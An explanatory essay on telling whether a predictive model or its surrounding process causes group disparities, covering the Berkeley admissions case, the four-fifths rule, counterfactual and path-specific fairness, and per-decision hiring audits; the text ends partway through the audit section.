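# Attributing group disparities to an AI system rather than to its surrounding process

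## What it means to attribute a disparity to a model

Employers, lenders, courts, hospitals and police forces use predictive software to help them make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, lend to, release or search. The results often differ between groups. For example, a company may interview a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants, or a bank may refuse loans to a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants. This difference is a disparity, whatever its cause. When the groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination, people want to know whether the software produced the disparity.

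Attributing a disparity means showing with evidence whether it comes from the model or from the process around it. A model is a formula that a computer fits to past records and then uses to score new people. Attribution is difficult because the model is only one part of the process. People choose the records, the quantity to predict and the score that counts as a yes, and people usually act on the result. The whole process, from who enters it to the final decision, is called the pipeline. A gap can enter anywhere in the pipeline, and the remedy depends on where. For example, if few women saw a job advertisement, retraining the model won't fix that.

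Public argument about AI often skips this step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that automated hiring tools can shut out qualified workers because the tools' training data do not sufficiently reflect all workers. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. The warning is a fairly specific causal claim, since it blames the training data. It may be true of one employer's tool but not another's, and a table of who got interviews would look much the same in both cases.

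### One hiring process, step by step

*Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on testing real decision systems, treats hiring as a series of small decisions, including sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. To see where a disparity can enter, imagine a lift repair company that wants to use scoring software to help hire technicians.

The company advertises on a trade forum with mostly male readers, so few women apply. Before the model scores anyone, the company is already going to hire far more men than women. An advertisement can cause this disparity in counts without causing a disparity in rates, where the company interviews a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men.

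The next stage is the record, an application form with fields for dates of employment but none for anything else a person did in those years. If an applicant spent eighteen months at home with a child and took an evening course during that time, the form shows only a gap.

The company then has to pick a target, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. It wants good technicians but has no record of who was good, so it uses its record of who stayed for two years. Suppose women left sooner in the past because supervisors gave them the worst shifts. Women then have a lower base rate of staying, which is how common staying is in each group before any model is used. Even perfectly accurate predictions of staying would reflect the supervisors' conduct in every new score.

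The model itself first comes in at the fitting stage, which sets how much weight each recorded detail gets. If the past hires were nearly all men, the weights reflect which details were associated with staying in the job among men, and the predictions for women may be worse. Fitting may also put heavy weight on unbroken employment when another detail would have predicted staying just as well.

A threshold turns scores into decisions. The company has 380 interview slots and sets the threshold to fill them. If it has 100 slots next year, the gap between men and women may widen or narrow even though the model hasn't changed. A recruiter then reviews the list, removing some names and adding a few people who scored below the threshold. A recruiter who adds men more readily than women widens the gap after the software has finished. The textbook chapter notes that so-called automated systems rarely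 operate without any human judgment, so the final figures usually reflect both the model and human discretion.

### Compared with what?

The claim "the model caused the gap" is incomplete, because a cause makes a difference relative to some alternative and the claim doesn't name one. The two situations being compared form the contrast. Most cases about AI and discrimination depend on one of four contrasts: the model versus no model, this model versus another available one, a person versus the same person with the protected attribute changed, and one causal path left open versus the same path closed.

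Suppose 1,000 men and 400 women apply to the lift company, and the company, using the software, interviews 30% of the men and 21% of the women.

| Situation | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software as the company uses it | 30% | 21% | 9 points |
| No software: recruiters read the same applications | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Another version, equally accurate, that ignores employment breaks | 29% | 26% | 3 points |
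| Same software, with the sex swapped in each person's file and nothing else altered | 30% | 21% | 9 points |
| Same software, with women's employment breaks set to the lengths typical of men | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Compared with the recruiters, the software narrows the gap by three points. Compared with the other version, it widens the gap by six. Changing the sex in the file changes no score, because the software never receives that entry, so in this comparison the company can truthfully deny that its software treats women differently. Yet four points of the nine-point gap arise through employment breaks, which women have more often. All of these statements are true of the same system on the same day. The six points and the four should not be added together, because they measure different things.

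Each contrast also has a weakness. Without the model, some earlier process would make the decisions, and if that process relies on bad enough recruiters, almost any software will look good by comparison. The comparison with another model requires an alternative that exists and does the job about as well. If every useful model would leave a nine-point gap, the gap should be attributed to the target or the records.

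Changing the protected attribute is probably the hardest comparison to define, because someone has to decide what else changes with it. *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses an experiment by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. Paired testers differed in race or sex but wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed one script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The experimenters held dress and manner fixed, but not accent. If dealers also react to dress and manner, the $1,100 understates the disparity Black buyers face. Statistics cannot settle whether accent is part of race or merely correlated with it.

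The chapter distinguishes experiments of this kind from experiments that change the *procedure*. For example, an editor might randomly assign submitted papers to referees who can see the author's name or to referees who cannot, and then compare how women's papers fare. The papers and their authors are real, and sex is used only to sort the results, so nobody has to imagine a woman as a man. Comparing outcomes with and without a model, or between two models, works the same way, which is a good practical reason to prefer these comparisons where a company will allow them. However, they cannot show how a gap arises.

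### Paths, common causes and missing people

Researchers describe routes with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that a change in the first would change the second. Disability is a better example here than sex because disability has causes of its own.

In a causal diagram, one arrow runs directly from "disability" to "interview". A second path runs from disability to interview through "employment break", because illness keeps people out of work and the software marks breaks down. "Age" has arrows to both disability and interview, because disability becomes more common as people get older and the software also marks down old training certificates.

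The employment break is a mediator, meaning that the attribute influences it and it influences the result. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the attribute and the result. The gap between disabled and other applicants then has up to three parts. The direct effect is the part that does not run through any other measured characteristic, here the straight arrow. The indirect effect runs through characteristics that the attribute has influenced, here the break. The spurious effect comes from shared causes. Disabled applicants are older on average and would get fewer interviews for that reason even if disability made no difference. "Spurious" describes only the link with disability, since the older applicants still lose interviews because of their age and may have a complaint about that.

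Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which characteristics the company measures. If the company starts to record another characteristic that disability influences, some of the effect that looked direct may turn out to be indirect, even though nobody's treatment has changed.

Analysts often "control for" a characteristic, which means comparing only people who are alike in it. Controlling for age removes a distortion, but if analysts control for employment breaks, they remove part of what they are investigating. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and only the diagram distinguishes them, so a long list of controls doesn't show that a study was careful.

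Selection into the data can also create patterns that do not exist in the population and hide patterns that do. The company knows whether someone stayed for two years only if it hired them. Suppose it hired anyone with either a high test score or a glowing reference. Everyone hired with a low score must then have had a glowing reference, so scores and references look negatively correlated among hires even if they were unrelated among applicants. Arrest records and data on approved loans or admitted students have the same problem, because an earlier decision determined who was included.

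*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) develops a general method for splitting a raw gap into these parts. It also argues that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish one causal mechanism from another, even with unlimited data. For example, one lift company might mark down disability itself, while another marks down age and has disabled applicants who are older. A table of disability against interviews, however large, can look the same for both companies. Recording age would distinguish these two cases, but the analyst would still need a reason from outside the data to believe that no other common cause is missing.

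The same work links the parts to two doctrines of discrimination law. Disparate treatment, where a decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule falls harder on one group, also includes the other parts, except what the employer can justify as necessary to the business. Applying that exception requires a judgment about which paths are acceptable, which no estimate can provide.

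### Graduate admissions at Berkeley, 1973

The standard worked example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which involved no software. For autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of men (3,738 of 8,442) and about 35% of women (1,494 of 4,321) across 101 graduate departments and programmes. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) calculated that the university would have admitted 277 more women if men and women had been equally likely to be admitted, a shortfall too large for chance to plausibly explain.

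Departments, not the university as a whole, mostly decide whom to admit, so the three researchers looked for the departments responsible for the disparity. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. The university-wide shortfall of 277 women did not appear in the department-level results.

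The disparity arose because the departments that drew many women tended to be harder to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues compare this to a fishnet with two sizes of mesh. All the fish are the same size, but the females swim at the small mesh and the males at the large one, so only males get through. The paper also gives an example with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits half of each sex (200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women), and "social warfare" admits a third of each (50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women). Across both departments, 45% of men are admitted but only 38% of women, though neither department treats the sexes unequally.

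*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reproduces figures for the six largest departments that show the same thing with real applicants.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
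| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to A or B, where most applicants got in. The gap across the six departments is larger than the campus-wide one and is evidently the source of the 14% that Plečko and Bareinboim give for Berkeley as a whole. Textbooks present the case as Simpson's paradox, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, define as an association that holds in a whole population and reverses in every subpopulation. Berkeley fits this definition only loosely, since men did slightly better in C and E.

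To compare the sexes fairly across departments, Freedman and colleagues give both the same mix of applications. They multiply each sex's admission rate in a department by that department's share of all 4,526 applicants, and add up:

adjusted rate = Σ (department's share of all applicants × that sex's admission rate there)

The result is 39% for men and 43% for women, but the advantage for women depends on department A, which had 108 female applicants. Without that department, the same calculation gives about 33% for each sex. Bickel and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the whole campus. They found that Berkeley admitted 60 more women than expected in 1973, a significant difference, and that there was no significant difference in either direction in the previous four years. They warn that a net figure near zero can also arise when opposite biases in different departments cancel out.

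Sex can affect admission directly, or indirectly through the choice of department. Comparing men and women within a department blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct effect, which does not favour men. This is strong evidence against the complaint that admissions committees marked women down, but it depends on two assumptions. The first, which the study states openly, is that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified. If only exceptionally able women applied to engineering in 1973, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination. The second is that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal pressed Bickel on this point, suggesting the applicant's state of residence as a possible factor.

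A complaint about the university as a whole is different. A department may have put women off through its prospectus or reputation, or the university may have funded fewer places in the subjects that women chose. Both affect the admission figures through the choice of department, so an analyst who holds department fixed removes their effects from the comparison. Conditioning on department therefore settles the complaint only if the choice of department is not part of it. World Economics Association's *Simpson's Paradox* makes the general point that different causal structures can lead to radically different conclusions from the same Berkeley numbers.

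Bickel and colleagues wrote that finding no bias in admissions did not rule it out elsewhere. They placed the cause largely before anyone applied, writing that women "are shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and less well-funded fields. US courts have sometimes found the use of the mediator itself unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and Black workers were less likely to have one. Controlling for education might well have made the gap disappear, but the Supreme Court ruled the requirement unlawful because the company could not show that the jobs called for it.

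### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Regulators need a measure that is simpler to compute. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. For the women who applied to the lift company, the impact ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70.

The best-known yardstick is the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate that disadvantages the group. The rule is part of guidelines on employee selection that several agencies adopted in August 1978 (EEOC, *Questions & Answers*). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) considers how existing adverse impact law may apply to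 selection tools that use AI.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The Justice Department has concluded that they violate the Constitution by pressing employers to discriminate by race. A proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected that the EEOC would take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, though this would not bind the other agencies. The underlying ban on unjustified disparate impact is in the Civil Rights Act, as Burrows stresses, and employers will presumably keep computing the ratio.

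The four-fifths rule is a screening test for employment decisions, and it reveals little about what causes a disparity. Applying its arithmetic to Berkeley's graduate admissions shows why. Across the campus, women's admission rate was 0.78 times men's, just under the threshold. Among the six large departments, only department A had a ratio below four-fifths, and there men had the lower admission rate. Which group the test flags as disadvantaged therefore depends on whether the decisions are pooled or examined by department.

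The choice of cut-off can also change the disparity measured for a model. Suppose 10% of men and 5% of women score above 80, while 50% of men and 40% of women score above 50. With a cut-off of 80, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50. Lowering the cut-off to 50 raises the ratio to 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though the model and the applicants are the same. Other statistics cited for or against a model have a similar limit, including calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group.

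Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection process shows adverse impact overall should examine its individual components, which helps narrow down the cause. The lift company could compute one ratio for the software's shortlist and another for the recruiter's changes to it, to see at which stage the disparity arises. If it arises at the shortlist, the cause could still be the weights, the two-year target or the blank dates on the form, and the company would have to rerun that stage with one of them changed to find out which.

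## Counterfactual fairness and the law-school admissions example

The Berkeley figures compare groups of different people, so they cannot show whether a particular woman would have been admitted had she been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion for questions about one person. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything in their record that group membership influences changed to match. The lift company swaps the sex in an applicant's file but leaves the employment break as it was, whereas under the 2017 criterion the break would change too.

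### Computing a counterfactual

To work out what would have happened to one person, an analyst needs a causal diagram and equations that give each variable's value from its causes. The equations include unrecorded background traits, which account for the differences between people with similar records. Together, the equations are called a structural causal model.

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded characteristics, and Ŷ(a) the prediction a person would get if A were a. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with A = a and X = x, every possible prediction y and every other value a′,

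P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the probability of prediction y for the person as she is, and the right side is the probability for the same person with the attribute changed. The facts after the bar are the same on both sides because the analyst infers her background traits from her real record in both cases. Kusner and colleagues compare each person with herself because an average can hide effects on individuals. If changing everyone's race would help half the applicants and hurt the other half equally, the average effect would be zero even though race affects every decision.

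The computation has three steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Black applicants an average college grade of 3.0 and white applicants 3.2, and treats the difference as an effect of race. One Black applicant has a 3.1.

1. Infer the background traits ("abduction"). Her grade is 0.1 above the model's figure for Black applicants, so her background term is +0.1.
2. Change the attribute ("action"). Set her race to white and keep the +0.1.
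3. Recompute everything downstream ("prediction"). Her grade becomes 3.3, and the analyst runs the predictor again.

A predictor that uses the raw grade gives her a better score at 3.3 than at 3.1, so it fails. A predictor that uses only the +0.1 gives her the same score both times, so it passes. In general, a predictor passes if it relies only on things the protected attribute does not influence.

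Deleting the attribute from the inputs is a different matter, and it can introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers (U) have more accidents (Y) and also prefer red cars (X). People of one race (A) like red cars more but drive no worse than anyone else. In a simple linear version, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. An insurer that predicts accidents from the car alone overcharges that race. If the insurer fits a regression to both the car and race, the result is

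Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The regression uses race to subtract race's influence on the choice of car, leaving only aggressive driving, so the predictor that takes race as an input is the fair one in this scenario.

### Predicting first-year grades

The main example in the 2017 paper uses a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school. A school might want to predict this first-year grade when choosing among applicants. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence all three academic measures, so they could not use GPA or LSAT directly.

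They built fair predictors from two competing causal models. One model assumes an unrecorded trait, "knowledge", which is independent of race and sex and raises GPA, LSAT and first-year grade. Its equation for GPA is

GPA = constant + w₁ × knowledge + w₂ × race + w₃ × sex + noise

and the equations for the other two measures are similar. The predictor "Fair K" infers each student's knowledge and uses nothing else. The rival model has no knowledge variable:

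GPA = constant + w₂ × race + w₃ × sex + residual

"Fair Add" predicts first-year grades from the GPA and LSAT residuals, the parts of those scores that race and sex don't explain. In this model, the residuals count as the student's own. Kusner and colleagues fitted each predictor to 80% of the data and measured its error on the remaining 20%.

| Predictor | What it uses | Root-mean-square error |
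|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | GPA and LSAT residuals | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the full predictor's. It is unclear whether this is a real loss, because the errors measure distance from first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe race and sex have distorted.

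They also tested the full and unaware predictors for counterfactual fairness. They fitted the knowledge model to the real data, used it to generate students, generated the same students again with race or sex changed, and compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the unaware one. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model gave sex almost no influence on GPA or LSAT.

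This test assumes that the knowledge model is true. Kusner and colleagues defend that as normal practice for studying how an algorithm behaves on a limited sample, which is reasonable, but it means the example demonstrates a method and is only weak evidence about how race affects grades at real law schools. The survey also covers only people admitted to law school, and race and grades may be related differently among them than among all applicants. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, agrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this kind of selection is an extremely important problem for causal models.

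### Permitted and forbidden paths

The original criterion is too strict for many disputes because it forbids every causal path from the protected attribute to the prediction. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if sex and admission share no hidden causes, a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at equal rates. Under that assumption, Berkeley would fail the criterion even if every department had treated men and women alike.

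Path-specific criteria permit the attribute to influence the decision along some paths and forbid it along others. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two defaults. A sceptic treats every path as suspect unless it runs through a "resolving variable", a characteristic, such as perhaps department choice, whose dependence on the attribute people accept as non-discriminatory. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, such as a name, which ought not to matter. The two defaults therefore treat unexamined characteristics differently. If the lift company's software used commuting distance and nobody had asked why it differs between groups, the sceptic would count the effect of distance against the software and the benevolent observer would not.

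Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths, and call the choice of those paths a "domain specific issue". In their example of a hiring agency, a strength test that fewer women pass may be a legitimate path for construction work and an illegitimate one for accounting. They would forbid the path through an applicant's number of children for both jobs.

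They also applied the method to records of criminal defendants in Florida, allowing race to affect predicted reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In an unconstrained predictor, changing race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding that multiple between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race from the predictor reduced it to 64.0%. Someone who thinks police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would reject prior convictions as a fair path, and would probably say 1.3 understates the discrimination.

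After someone forbids a path, engineers have to remove its influence. Nabi and Shpitser average over the characteristics on the path, which discards the applicant's individual information about them. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the characteristic instead. Suppose disability adds twelve months to employment breaks on average, and the lift company decides that these extra months should not count. The software then scores a disabled applicant with a fourteen-month break as if the break had lasted two months, so it still uses the part of the break that disability does not explain.

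Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions as fair when it operates through department choice. Kusner and colleagues agree because applicants choose their department freely, whereas Bickel and colleagues blamed women's upbringing and schooling for their choices. All of them could agree on every arrow in the causal diagram and still disagree about whether the university had wronged anyone. Silva calls the choice of what to protect a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. In US employment cases, that judgement can fall to a court, as it did with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

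### Formulas for the three effects

Plečko and Bareinboim give formulas for the size of each part of a gap. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built them into a tool that takes a dataset and writes a report. In the formulas, y is the outcome, a₀ and a₁ are the two values of the protected attribute, c stands for the common causes and m for the mediators. The sums run over every combination of c and m.

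Gap = P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

Total effect = Σ [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] × P(c)

Spurious effect = gap − total effect

Direct effect = Σ [P(y | a₁, c, m) − P(y | a₀, c, m)] × P(m | a₀, c) × P(c)

Indirect effect = Σ P(y | a₀, c, m) × [P(m | a₁, c) − P(m | a₀, c)] × P(c)

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes but the mediators keep the pattern they have in group a₀. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when only the pattern of the mediators changes.

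Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lift company, and 200 of them are disabled. Among disabled applicants, 80% are over fifty, compared with 30% of the others. Whatever their age, 50% of disabled applicants have an employment break, compared with 10% of the others. The software selects 40% of younger applicants who have no disability and no break. That rate falls by 10 percentage points for being over fifty, by 20 for a break and by 5 for disability itself. As a result, the company interviews 35% of non-disabled applicants and 17% of disabled applicants, a gap of 18 points.

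The direct effect is 5 points, since the software deducts 5 points for disability at every age, with or without a break. The indirect effect is 8 points, because the software deducts 20 points for a break and breaks are 40 percentage points more common among disabled applicants. The total effect is therefore 13 points, and the remaining 5 points of the gap are spurious, from age. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because the software applies each penalty independently. They would not if it deducted more for a break when the applicant was disabled. In general, the total effect is the direct effect of going from a₀ to a₁ minus the indirect effect of going from a₁ back to a₀.

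Every quantity on the right-hand sides is a frequency that an analyst can count, but these frequencies yield causal effects only under three assumptions. The analyst must have sorted the variables correctly into common causes and mediators. No unrecorded factor may influence more than one of the attribute, the mediators and the result. The data must also contain people from both groups in each combination of circumstances, so that the groups can be compared.

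When a hidden factor makes a path's effect impossible to estimate, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the factor or estimating the combined effect of a larger set of paths that includes the forbidden one. The combined estimate gives an upper limit on the forbidden path's effect if all the paths have effects in the same direction. Nabi and Shpitser object to deleting arrows from the causal graph until the effect can be estimated, which they call "redefining success".

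Berarducci and colleagues' own examples show how much the result depends on which variables are treated as common causes and which as mediators. They used US census records to study why women are more likely than men to have an income below $50,000. In one analysis, they treated education as a common cause and working hours as a mediator, and found that about 16 points of a 19-point gap were a direct effect of sex. In another, they treated household relationship and native country as common causes, and hours and occupation as mediators. They found that 97% of a 17-point gap was spurious and that there was "no substantial discrimination".

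The second conclusion is hard to accept. The relationship variable has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it largely reveals a person's sex, and being a wife does not cause someone to be female. If marriage and family roles affect women's pay, relationship is a mediator and its contribution is indirect. The first analysis makes a similar mistake by treating education as a cause of sex. The tool computed the formulas correctly both times, but an employer who received only the second report might think the data showed no discrimination.

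### Models that fit equally well

People can usually use evidence to argue about a causal diagram. The equations behind an individual counterfactual are harder to test, because two sets of equations can share a diagram, fit every observation and still imply different counterfactuals for the same person. Kusner and colleagues concede that such equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments.

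An example adapted from one of Silva's shows that data can't always establish whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. Half of group A scores 150 on an exam and half scores 160. Half of group B scores 155 and half scores 165. A predictor subtracts the group average from each score, so each group has equal numbers at −5 and +5. In one possible world, belonging to group B adds five points to everyone's score. A person who scored 150 in group A would have scored 155 in group B, the prediction would stay at −5, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. In another, people who score 150 in group A would have scored 165 in group B, and those who score 160 would have scored 155. Changing a person's group would then change the sign of their prediction, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. The observed scores are identical in both worlds, and so are the results of any experiment that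 assigned people to groups at random, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

The example also bears on whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the first amounts to the second. The predictor above satisfies demographic parity in both worlds but is counterfactually fair in only one, so Silva is right that parity does not guarantee the stronger property. However, no data can show which world we are in, and therefore whether the predictor is counterfactually fair.

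When several causal models are plausible, Kusner and colleagues recommend requiring approximate fairness under all of them at once. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) offers another way to combine them. Using several models protects against choosing one because it is convenient, provided at least one is close to the truth. Agreement among researchers offers weaker protection. *FairPFN* (2024) describes the law-school diagram as "widely agreed upon", yet *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) reworks the same example with a different kind of counterfactual and reaches different conclusions about which predictors are acceptable.

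The difficulty is smaller for analysts explaining a group gap, because the formulas for direct, indirect and spurious effects give averages and don't require equations for individuals. Analysts can therefore often estimate how much of a gap arises through employment breaks, even when they can't tell which applicants lost an interview because of a break.

### Changing a person's race

In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), Lily Hu sets out a different objection, made by the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann. On this view, being Black in the United States partly consists in facing certain barriers in schooling, work and health. A diagram that draws race as one box, with arrows to separate boxes for school performance and income, treats some of the things that make up race as its effects. If so, it makes little sense to change someone's race while holding the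 rest fixed.

Hu adds that experiments which swap names on identical résumés depend on the social meaning of race, even though their interpretation leaves it out. Researchers compare the names Greg and Jamal, rather than Katie and Claire, because only the first pair corresponds to a social hierarchy.

Kasirzadeh and Smart make a related point in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), using the law-school example. Before anyone can test a prediction, someone has to choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. If a Black student had been white, would she have had the same parents, or lived in the same neighbourhood? These questions cannot be answered from the data, and her LSAT score in the imaginary world depends on the answers chosen.

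Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) summarises a narrower reply that Greiner and Rubin offered in 2011. A researcher cannot change an applicant's race but can change what a decision-maker perceives, for example by putting another name on the application. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend intervening on proxies such as names instead of race.

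The perceived-race reply seems sound to me for the decisions it covers, because it specifies the contrast exactly: the same file with a different signal of race. But it covers only the effects that follow from someone perceiving a person's race. The law-school models assume that race affected grades and exam scores years earlier, and an employer's or admissions officer's perception can't substitute for that earlier influence. The reply therefore supports estimates of race's direct effect at the point of decision, but the objection still applies to most of its indirect effects.

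### Fewer graduates and less diversity

Even with an agreed causal model, a college might not want to follow these criteria. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied admissions policies with limited places, for decision-makers who value having more graduates and, to varying degrees, more students from a disadvantaged group. They proved that for almost every population, policies that satisfy most of the popular causal criteria, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that all of those decision-makers would prefer the same alternative policy. "Almost every" here means, roughly, that a population drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

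The paper illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated college applicants. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected preparation and test scores, and the college saw only race and the test score. For each fairness criterion in the paper, another policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy that satisfied the criterion. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

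To see why admission becomes a lottery, suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 60% chance. Fairness requires that her chance equal the average chance of all the people she might have been in the other group. Nobody has a chance above 60%, so the average can reach 60% only if every one of those people has exactly 60%. If she might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have a 60% chance. Applying the criterion to the other applicants in her own group shows that their chances must be 60% too. Adding a characteristic that race does not influence, such as age, doesn't help much, because the college could then admit people by age but still not by score.

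The lottery result does not hold when changing race would move everyone's score by the same amount. The college can then set cut-offs that differ by that amount and still select on scores. Fair Add assumes such constant shifts, so the law-school predictor avoids the lottery result by relying on an assumption that no experiment could check. Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant shifts are rare in practice, which seems likely for schooling, where the effects of race are so varied.

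Silva defends counterfactual fairness more broadly in his note. It constrains predictions, and a college can still pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it uses those predictions to make offers. He also questions whether admissions should maximise graduations. If disadvantaged students graduate less often because life remains harder for them after admission, such a policy makes that hardship a reason to admit fewer of them. Silva grants that admitting students who are likely to fail may not help them, and suggests that institutions share the burden of failure, for instance by letting students transfer easily to another programme.

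The theorem compares policies only by their results, so it does not address the objection that letting race influence a decision is wrong in itself. The better policies also generally use a separate cut-off for each group, and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. The theorem matters less for attribution than for design. A college might reasonably refuse to adopt counterfactual fairness as a rule and still use path effects to identify the sources of its admissions gap.

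### Audits of single decisions

Auditors have begun to apply counterfactuals to individual decisions. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) adapted the law-school example to an imaginary admissions process with a top school's entry requirements. It used a causal model to recompute each applicant's grades and scores as if everyone were white, or everyone male, and counted individual cases of discrimination.

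Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, drops the causal model. The method is for applicant-tracking software, which employers use to collect and screen applications. An auditor sorts the software's inputs into protected ones, including close proxies, and "merit" ones. The auditor then sets the protected inputs to the values of the advantaged group, leaves the merit inputs alone, and scores the application again:

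shift = actual score − score with the protected inputs reset

A shift of −10 means the protected inputs lowered the applicant's score by ten points. If resetting those inputs turns a rejection into an acceptance, the applicant counts as harmed in the audit.

Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so he tested the method on classifiers built for the purpose. One used census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for passing the screening, and treated sex, race and age over forty as protected inputs. Resetting these inputs to the supposedly advantaged values changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.90% of all decisions were harmful rejections, in which someone failed but would have passed after the reset. In the other 7.1%, someone passed but would have failed after the reset. Since only 12.8% of people passed originally, the reset would have rejected more than half of them.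 At least one of the supposedly advantaged values evidently lowered many scores, and an auditor should find out which before calling the baseline privileged.

The method worked well for finding the harmed applicants. A reviewer who looked at the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of those applicants, compared with 6% for a reviewer who picked cases by group membership. The method's explanations are incomplete. In Barach's worked case, an applicant lost 38.1 points because of the protected inputs, but the itemised list for sex, age and race accounts for only 21.5 of them, because it comes from a simplified linear copy of the classifier.

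Barach also compares the average shifts with the gaps in selection rates and takes their agreement to confirm that the method is faithful. The second classifier used records of Florida defendants, with a low-risk prediction as the favourable result.

| Data and attribute | Difference between groups in average shift | Difference in selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 15.4 score points | 17.0 percentage points |
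| Census, race | 7.9 score points | 8.7 percentage points |
| Florida defendants, race | 1.2 score points | 27.2 percentage points |

The census rows look like striking agreement, but the Florida row has the largest gap and the smallest shift. Barach's own algebra explains both. When a score is a weighted sum of inputs, the difference in average shift is

Σ weight × (average in one group − average in the other), over the protected inputs only

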